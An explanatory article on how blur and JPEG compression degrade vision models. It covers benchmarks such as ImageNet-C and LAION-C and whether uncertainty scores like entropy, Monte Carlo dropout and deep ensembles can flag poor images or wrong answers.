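# Image degradation as a stress test for vision models, and predicted uncertainty as a warning of poor input

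## Blur, compression and how a model reports uncertainty

A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs an answer, such as the name of an object, the outline of a tumour or a match between two faces. Developers mostly train and test these models on clean, sharp pictures. In ordinary use, shaky hands and missed focus blur pictures, and phones and websites compress them to save space. To measure the effect, researchers damage images with known answers by a controlled amount and count how often the model still answers correctly. They call this damage a corruption and its strength the severity, which runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe) in benchmarks such as ImageNet-C.

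Most models also attach probabilities to their answers, which can be used to compute how uncertain a model is about a given image. If this uncertainty rose whenever an image was too poor to use, it could warn someone to retake the picture or look at it in person. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the doubtful ones to a human. How well this works depends on what a corruption removes from an image and on what the uncertainty score measures.

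### What blur removes

Software blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. The simplest is the box kernel, in which all the weights are equal, so a 3 by 3 box gives each of its nine pixels a weight of one ninth. If a row of pixels crosses a sharp edge, with brightness 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90, averaging each pixel with the ones to its left and right gives 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90, and the edge becomes a ramp. Because the weights sum to 1, the overall brightness stays the same.

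Researchers more often use a Gaussian kernel, whose weights shrink smoothly with distance from the centre. Its width σ, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. The textbook chapter *Blur Filters* gives the share of contrast that a striped pattern keeps after Gaussian blur:

$$G(w) = \exp\left(-\frac{w^2\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

Here w is the spatial frequency of the stripes, which is 2π divided by the distance in pixels from one stripe to the next. With σ = 2, stripes 32 pixels apart keep about 93% of their contrast, stripes 8 pixels apart keep 29%, and stripes 4 pixels apart keep less than 1%. So large shapes come through nearly untouched while fur, fabric, small print and skin texture go. (The box kernel is less orderly. A 3-pixel box wipes out stripes 3 pixels apart, yet leaves a third of the contrast in the finest stripes possible, those that alternate from pixel to pixel.)

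A Gaussian blur can in theory be undone, because it weakens fine patterns without reducing them to exactly zero. But an ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, and a pattern whose contrast has fallen below one step disappears in the rounding.

### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG is the usual file format for photographs. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at reduced resolution, because human eyes are poor at seeing fine colour detail. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform converts the 64 pixel values in each block into 64 other numbers, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. One number represents the block's average brightness, and the rest represent patterns ranging from slow waves to the finest ripples. The transform loses no information apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

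The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each of the 64 numbers by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder later multiplies by the same step size. With a step of 16, a value of 235.6 becomes 14.7, rounds to 15, and is decoded as 240. A value of 5.2 becomes 0.3, rounds to 0, and is decoded as 0. The steps are larger for fine ripples than for slow waves, so fine ripples are lost first. In a smooth patch of a photograph, as few as six of the 64 numbers may remain nonzero.

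The quality factor, a setting from 1 to 100, controls how coarse the rounding is. TorchJPEG, a code library that reproduces the method of the widely used libjpeg software, multiplies a base table of steps by a percentage s:

$$s = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

It rounds the result and keeps every step between 1 and 255. For the brightness channel this gives the following steps.

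| Quality factor q | Scale s | Step for the block's average brightness | Step for the finest ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20% | 3 | 20 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 99 |
| 20 | 250% | 40 | 248 |
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 255 |
| 5 | 1000% | 160 | 255 |

JPEG stores a block's average brightness as a number eight times the average. At quality 10 it rounds this number to a multiple of 80, so the average can only take levels ten apart. A smoothly fading sky then changes in jumps at the block borders, producing the grid visible in badly compressed pictures. JPEG therefore adds false structure as well as removing real detail. The detail it removes depends on the picture. Blur weakens all stripes of a given width by the same proportion, whereas JPEG's rounding erases faint stripes and leaves strong ones mostly intact, so a bold outline can survive compression that removes the texture around it.

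Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks of the time on degraded copies of 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 categories. Even moderate Gaussian blur reduced accuracy considerably. In one case, blur with σ = 2 changed a network's answer from "Persian cat", which was correct, to "toy poodle". JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality factor fell below about 10. Dodge and Karam suggest, as a possible explanation, that the networks rely on specific textures, which blur removes.

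### From probabilities to an uncertainty score

A classifier ends in a layer that gives each possible class a raw score z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Dodge and Karam instead plotted the probability of the correct class for their example images, and found that it fell as quality fell, for every network and every corruption. But when a model's probability for "Persian cat" drops from 0.95 to 0.02, the model has become less certain if the remaining probability is spread over many animals, but not if 0.97 is on "toy poodle".

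Confidence looks at one class and ignores how the rest of the probability lies. Predictive entropy takes in all K classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. That maximum is 0.69 for two classes, 1.10 for three and 6.91 for a thousand, so raw entropies from models with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

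Suppose a three-class model outputs probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for a sharp photograph. The entropy terms are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, and the entropy is 0.39 nats. For a blurred copy, the model still picks the first class but outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The terms are now 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, and the entropy is 1.03 nats, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10.

A network can give a softmax probability of 1 to a point far from anything in its training data, a weakness that matters a lot for damaged images. Gal and Ghahramani showed the problem with a simple two-class sketch, in which the network extends the pattern it has learned into a region with no training data. Low entropy means that one network strongly favours one answer, but another network trained equally well on the same data might strongly favour a different one.

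### Disagreement between networks

Two popular methods measure that kind of disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed, does so with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same image through the network T times, and average the T sets of probabilities. They also proved that this approximates Bayesian inference, a formal way of averaging over all the models that fit the training data. The repeated passes make the method slower. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026) measured about 11 milliseconds for one pass over a slice of a brain scan on an ordinary processor, and about 0.4 seconds for 30.

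A deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network is trained on the whole training set, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, which made the networks differ enough to be useful. Training each network on a different resampling of the data made results worse. At test time, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities with equal weight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that Monte Carlo dropout can also be interpreted as an ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

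With M members, or M dropout passes, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}$$

The average entropy of the individual members represents aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the image itself. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned. More training data could in principle reduce it.

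Two ensembles of two members show the difference. In the first, the members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). In the second, both output (0.5, 0.5). Both ensembles average to (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 0.69 nats, so they cannot be told apart from the averaged probabilities alone. Each member of the first has an entropy of only 0.33, which leaves a mutual information of 0.37. Each member of the second has an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. A single network run once has zero mutual information by construction, so all of its entropy counts as aleatoric, however strange the image.

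Blur plausibly adds to both the aleatoric and the epistemic part of uncertainty. It makes the image ambiguous by removing the detail that would settle the answer, and it makes the image unlike the training pictures. The formula itself also has problems. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which the aleatoric score detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic one, and the epistemic score predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as the aleatoric one. It concludes that no exact split is possible. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) traced part of the cause to the mathematics. With a finite number of ensemble members, some combinations of the two parts cannot occur for any set of probabilities, and when confidence is high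 the aleatoric part must be the larger. The epistemic part also tends to shrink as models grow. Larger ensembles ease the problem.

Total uncertainty may be enough for a warning signal. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal define both quantities but use only predictive entropy as their score, because they argue it reflects everything a reviewer would see and act on. Splitting the total would help someone decide whether to retake a photograph or retrain the model, though the split is only a rough indication.

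### Calibration, ranking and selective prediction

Researchers judge these scores in more than one way. Calibration asks whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Among all images that a model answers with a confidence of about 0.8, it should be right about 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts N predictions into bins B₁ to B_S by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, giving fuller bins more weight:

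$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Here the positives are wrong answers and the score is entropy. Suppose a model has entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three images it gets right, and 0.4 and 0.9 on two it gets wrong. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to be given with more certainty than right ones.

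In selective prediction, the model answers when its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the other images to a person. Coverage is the share of images the model answers. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage, but it raises accuracy on the remaining images if the model tends to be more uncertain about the images it gets wrong.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in finding errors. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every image. All predictions fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. But right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5, and any confidence threshold accepts either every answer or none. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, make the same point about a model that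 ignores the image and always returns the overall frequency of each class, which they call "perfectly calibrated but uninformative".

Conversely, a model can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If the model reported 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, a threshold between the two would catch all 200 errors, and the AUROC would be 1. But the ECE would be 0.19 with a bin running from 0.9 to 1.

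In the brain-scan tests of Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, moderate defocus blur left the ECE at a low 0.03, but the AUROC for finding badly outlined slices was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Few slices failed under the milder corruptions, so the exact AUROC is not very reliable. Still, a reader who saw only the ECE would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Three questions to keep apart

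Claims that a model "knows" when an image is bad can rest on quite different measurements. There are three questions to put to any experiment on degraded images:

- Does average uncertainty rise with severity? This compares averages over whole sets of images and needs no knowledge of which answers were right.
- Does uncertainty rank wrong answers above right ones? This is an AUROC with errors as the positives, and selective prediction depends on it.
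- Does uncertainty separate degraded images from clean ones? This is also an AUROC, but with degraded images as the positives. A quality flag, the signal that an input may be too poor to use, depends on it.

Ovadia and colleagues write that, ideally, entropy should rise as corruption worsens and accuracy falls. This describes averages, and it can hold even when entropy doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers among equally degraded images. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 clean images wrong and 50 of 100 blurred ones, with an entropy of 0.2 for every clean image and 0.8 for every blurred one. Average entropy is four times higher for the blurred images and separates them perfectly from the clean ones, but it doesn't separate the 50 errors among them from the 50 correct answers. A threshold of 0.5 would send all 100 blurred images to a person, half of them needlessly, and let through all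 10 errors on clean images.

Pooling the images hides this. The AUROC for detecting errors across all 200 images is 0.74, which looks respectable, but all of it comes from blurred images having both more errors and more entropy. An error-detection score over mixed severities therefore needs a separate score for each severity alongside it.

Even if average uncertainty rises when images are degraded, it may not be possible to tell which images are degraded. Suppose a model's prediction entropies for clean images are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because some scenes are harder than others, and blur adds 0.1 to each. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the AUROC for telling blurred images from clean ones is still only about 0.6, because the differences between scenes are much larger than the shift. A researcher who made the blurred copies can compare each with its original, but a clinic or a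 border post has only the photograph it received.

An uncertainty score that detects errors well can be poor at detecting image damage. JPEG compression at moderate quality barely reduced the accuracy of the networks in Dodge and Karam's test, so a score that tracked errors well should have stayed low on most of those compressed images. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of clean images and 12% of compressed ones, and its uncertainty is 1 on every error and 0 otherwise. The score detects errors perfectly, but its AUROC for telling compressed images from clean ones is 0.51, which makes it almost useless as a quality flag. This would hardly matter for an application that only needs correct answers.

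## ImageNet-C and the measurement of accuracy under damage

Dodge and Karam damaged their 10,000 ImageNet photographs in five ways, one at a time and at increasing severity. They used Gaussian blur with σ from 1 to 9 pixels, random noise with a standard deviation from 10 to 100, reduced contrast, JPEG compression at quality factors from 20 down to 2, and JPEG2000, a newer compression format. The four networks ranged from GoogleNet, with 7 million adjustable weights, to VGG-16, with 138 million.

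Blur and noise reduced accuracy by far the most. At a noise level of 90, the networks averaged less than 20% accuracy, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. VGG-16 and GoogleNet, which have more layers than the other two, lost accuracy more slowly under noise. Lower contrast had little effect. JPEG and JPEG2000 compression noticeably reduced accuracy only when it was severe, which for JPEG2000 meant a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of how closely the compressed copy matches the original) below 30.

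To find out why blur and noise reduce accuracy so much, Dodge and Karam examined the layer outputs of VGG-16 as it processed the picture of the Persian cat. Blur barely changed the output of the first layer, but the change grew through the network, and by the last convolutional layer the output was very different from that for the sharp picture. Noise altered the first layer's output more, because many filters there respond to fine detail and so responded to the noise. This was one image in one network, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how general it is.

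### How ImageNet-C works

Dodge and Karam chose their own types and levels of damage, and a team that chose differently could have ranked the networks differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) standardized these choices in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, producing 75 damaged copies of the set. Some corruptions, such as fog, vary randomly from image to image.

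The table lists the types of damage and the percentage error on each for AlexNet, a network from 2012, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%.

| Group | Corruptions, with AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
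| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic stretching 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on ordinary images and keep the ImageNet-C corruptions for testing, because a network trained on those corruptions could score well without being robust to unfamiliar ones. They supply four extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur, for tuning.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of errors would let the hard ones dominate. The corruption error (CE) therefore divides a network's error E on corruption c by AlexNet's, after adding up the five severities s. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the result over all 15 types:

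$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}_c$$

Researchers usually multiply by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on everything and lower is better. A further measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, and so compares how much the two networks lose:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

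Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Its CE for defocus blur is 75, which means that its average error there is 75% of AlexNet's 82.0%, or 61.5%. Compared with its clean error it has lost 37.6 percentage points. AlexNet has lost 38.5, so the relative CE is 37.6 / 38.5, or 98. The same steps for glass blur and JPEG give this:

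| Corruption | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error | Points lost by ResNet-50 | Points lost by AlexNet | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 75 | 61.5% | 37.6 | 38.5 | 98 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 73.5% | 49.6 | 39.1 | 127 |
| JPEG | 77 | 46.7% | 22.8 | 17.2 | 133 |

(Hendrycks and Dietterich list 97, 126 and 132. The differences come from rounding in the published scores.)

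### More accurate, but more fragile?

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, yet its relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. VGG-19, which came out between the two, scores 122.9. On JPEG-compressed images, for example, ResNet-50 has a lower error rate than AlexNet, 46.7% against 60.7%, but its error rate on clean images is also much lower, and compression raises it by more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better scores on damaged images mostly reflected better overall accuracy.

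That conclusion depends heavily on the subtraction. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean images right, so it has less accuracy to lose. Another measure is the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps. Under JPEG compression, both keep 70%. Across all 15 corruptions, the published scores imply an average error of about 61% for ResNet-50 and 79% for AlexNet, so ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy and AlexNet 37%. Robustness improved by this measure. Both measures are valid, but whether newer networks are "less robust" depends on which one is used.

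Some later designs did better on all three measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4, so accuracy on clean images doesn't fully determine accuracy on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried running a noise-removal program on the images first, but this raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program smoothed away real detail in pictures that had no noise.

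All these scores count right and wrong answers and ignore confidence, though researchers have since run uncertainty methods on the same images.

### What a severity number means

The shared 1-to-5 scale invites the reader to treat severity 3 as one level of damage. It isn't. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the accuracy of another network, Inception v3, at each step of two corruptions:

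| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 68% | 63% | 54% | 31% | 10% |
| Fog | 67% | 64% | 60% | 58% | 51% |

The two start almost level and end 41 points apart. The mismatch also occurs between corruptions that look nearly the same. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, *SwordBench* (2026) reports a visible loss of accuracy from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. Its experiments leave out severity 5, where the damage often hides the object altogether. Hiding the object conflicts with the idea that a corruption leaves the correct answer intact. It also affects any test of uncertainty, because high uncertainty about an unrecognisable picture is appropriate.

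For newer models, how bad a picture looks is an even poorer guide to how much accuracy falls. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, on 42 corruptions. They set low, middle and high severities themselves, ordered by how bad the pictures look. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, mild glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. Glass blur even did more harm at low severity than at high. Saxena and colleagues suggest that most of these models cut a picture into small patches, and that shuffling pixels within a patch disrupts them more than changing its brightness. The pattern fits this hypothesis. Enlarging and warping images did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points, while strong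 JPEG compression did little harm.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the five steps with a continuous scale. It defines damage as one minus visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the information in a picture a human viewer can still take in. An intact picture scores 0 and a completely ruined one scores 1. Different corruptions can then share a scale, as far as the formula matches human sight. The formula can't handle geometric changes such as warping.

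They then measured how much of this scale ImageNet-C covers by dividing the scale into 40 bins and counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. The five steps of Gaussian blur covered 56% of the range, and those of motion blur and glass blur only 33%. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images in the milder half. These gaps can change which network ranks higher. Of two versions of a ResNet-50 trained on artificially stylised pictures, one scored better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and the other over the whole range. The missing milder half matters for a quality flag because many real photographs are only slightly blurred or noisy, and deciding whether to accept a picture is hardest in these cases.

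### Fifteen corruptions that overlap

Averaging over 15 types gives each the same weight, but several of them test much the same thing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this by training. They trained one network on images damaged by corruption a, an identical one on images damaged by b, and an ordinary one on clean images. Robustness R is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps. The overlap between a and b is

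$$O_{a,b} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_b^{a}-R_b^{0}}{R_b^{b}-R_b^{0}}+\frac{R_a^{b}-R_a^{0}}{R_a^{a}-R_a^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

where the upper letter gives the training corruption (0 for none) and the lower letter the test corruption. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its accuracy under shot noise, one trained on shot noise keeps 80%, and one trained on Gaussian noise keeps 70%. Training on Gaussian noise has then brought 30 of the 40 points that training on shot noise itself would bring, a ratio of 0.75. If the ratio is also 0.75 the other way round, the overlap is 0.75.

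Laugros and colleagues trained thirty networks of two designs to measure the overlap between every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, and both designs gave similar results. The three types of noise overlapped heavily, and the corruptions that destroy texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG) also overlapped with one another. A network that gets better at handling lost texture therefore improves on many of the corruptions averaged in the mCE, while one that gets better at handling brightness improves on only one.

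Four published methods for making a ResNet-50 more robust lowered its average CE by 10 to 22 points on the eight most overlapping corruptions, but by only 5 to 10 on the other seven. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers tuning their methods on an unbalanced benchmark. That is plausible, but the ordinary ResNet-50 also had a higher average CE on the eight to begin with (81 against 73), which left more room to improve.

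They also tested two kinds of damage that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it. Three of the four "robust" networks did worse on these than the ordinary one. DeepAugment, the method that gained most on ImageNet-C, raised the CE for the covering square from 63 to 72. The mCE doesn't measure performance on partly covered pictures, even though ordinary accidents such as a thumb over the lens produce them.

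### The files are JPEGs

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that they saved their damaged images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Light compression does little harm on its own, as Dodge and Karam found, but it can do a great deal when added to other damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares the released files with the same corruptions applied in memory, without saving. An Inception v3 trained on noisy images scored 57% under the strongest Gaussian noise when it was applied in memory, but 10% on the released files. In one example, the model's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, though a person would struggle to tell the two pictures apart.

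Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. A researcher using the files would conclude that the training hardly worked. The gain was probably smaller on the files because the network had adapted to purely random noise and JPEG's rounding changed the fine structure of that noise.

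The JPEG files are arguably the fairer test, because a noisy phone photograph is normally saved as a JPEG too. But scores from the two versions are not comparable, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists the versions as separate corruptions.

### The same template under the microscope

Other fields have copied the design, replacing snow and fog with corruptions that affect their own images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to digital pathology, in which software examines scanned slides of tissue and cells. The paper uses nine types of corruption at five levels of severity: JPEG compression, pixelation, defocus blur, motion blur, brightness, saturation, hue, marks from a pathologist's pen, and air bubbles under the cover glass. It applies them to PatchCamelyon,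 where the task is to spot cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and LocalTCT, which has six classes of cells from cervical screening.

Experts checked 135 damaged images from each of two collections, PatchCamelyon and LocalTCT, to judge whether the damage was realistic and whether they could still make the diagnosis. ImageNet-C did not include this check. For PatchCamelyon, the experts judged 127 images likely to occur in practice and diagnosed 118 correctly. For LocalTCT, they judged 130 likely to occur and diagnosed 127 correctly. Although each set of 135 came from only three original images, the check gives an estimate of how often the damage made the diagnosis unrecognisable, about one in eight images for PatchCamelyon.

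Thirteen networks made roughly twice as many errors on damaged images as on clean ones, with ratios from 1.8 to 2.8. Like the relative CE, these ratios can make a network look worse because it does better on clean images. On PatchCamelyon, AlexNet went from 14.9% error to 26.9% and got the best ratio, 1.80, while MobileNetV2 went from 9.7% to 26.6% and got the worst, 2.75. The two had nearly the same error on damaged slides, and MobileNetV2's ratio was higher only because it made fewer errors on clean ones.

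The pathology benchmark also measures confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the clean copy and five damaged copies of each image, and calculated the percentage of pairs in which the more damaged copy got the higher confidence. Random ordering would give 50%. The networks scored between 36% and 54%, so confidence was a poor indicator of how damaged a single image was, and in some networks it was no better than chance. Average confidence could still fall with severity, but that would be little help to a laboratory deciding whether to rescan a particular slide.

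Finally, they tested whether performance on artificially damaged images predicts performance in real use. The LocalTCT test images came from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training data. Error at these hospitals had no correlation with error on clean validation images (−0.02) but a moderate one with error on damaged images (0.45). On PatchCamelyon the correlation rose less, from 0.37 with clean images to 0.51 with damaged ones. Each correlation was calculated from 30 points, which is too few to conclude much from the PatchCamelyon difference. The LocalTCT result is some evidence that a network's performance on simulated damage predicts its performance on images from unfamiliar scanners and stains.

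### LAION-C and damage that models have not met

ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar images because networks of its time trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many newer models learn from LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures gathered from the web. Web pictures are often shaky or compressed, so LAION already contains blur and JPEG artefacts. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found matching pictures for all four groups of them. They also compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the features that a network extracts. ImageNet-C's distance from LAION was about 40, and their new benchmark's was about 70.

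A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to similar damage during training more than an ability to handle unfamiliar damage. Such exposure can raise scores, as it did for the noise-trained Inception v3. But Li and colleagues did not retrain a model without the blurred pictures, so it is still unknown how much of the progress comes from exposure.

Their benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web, each at five levels:

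- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes scatters up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares over the picture.
- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.

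The task is easier than in ImageNet because it has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing gives about 6% accuracy. There are 131,040 images. At the strongest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object.

For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to answer, and gave 11,400 answers in all. Each student worked on two of the distortions, so each human score comes from only about six people. The table gives the accuracy of the students and of the best of 18 models for each distortion, averaged over the five levels.

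| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person on each. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, but both are now several generations old.

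The low scores don't by themselves prove that the distortions are new to the models, because Li and colleagues tuned the strongest level until the accuracy of either people or a mid-sized network fell to chance. Heavier damage would also increase the distance from LAION. Li and colleagues did show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify. After training on the distortions, one large model rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. For someone choosing a model for a clinic or a border post, everyday blur remains the more relevant test, even if the model has trained on it.

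Shen and colleagues found less favourable results for the models. They collected about 70,000 judgements of damaged images from 7,718 people online, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of damage, and the gap was largest for blur. The best networks beat people only under some conditions, for instance when Gaussian noise had destroyed more than about 85% of the visible information. These findings are compatible with the LAION-C results, since LAION-C contains no blur and the models' biggest leads are on pictures where something covers the object or changes its brightness. Li and colleagues suspect that when stickers cover the object, the models succeed by using the background still visible between them.

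People and models also fail on different pictures. The models' agreement with people stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of right and wrong answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A person looking at a doubtful image could therefore correct some of a model's mistakes. But when stickers or shapes covered most of the object, even the best person was right less often than the best model, so sending such a picture to a person would on average make the answer worse.

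## Uncertainty methods compared on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on corrupted images, much as ImageNet-C had been used to test accuracy. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, using only uncorrupted pictures. They then tested both networks on 16 types of corruption at five intensities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

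The comparison covered seven methods:

- Plain softmax takes the confidence of a single network as it comes.
- Temperature scaling corrects that network's probabilities after training, using a single number.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages 128 passes through one network.
- A deep ensemble averages ten separately trained networks.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range for each weight instead of one value, and averages 128 passes with weights drawn from those ranges.
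- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI confine the randomness to the end of the network, which makes them much cheaper to run.

Full SVI was hard to get working on ImageNet, so only six methods competed there.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number T before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 spreads the probabilities out and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 does the opposite. The largest score stays the largest, so the model's answer doesn't change. Developers choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out clean images with known answers. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

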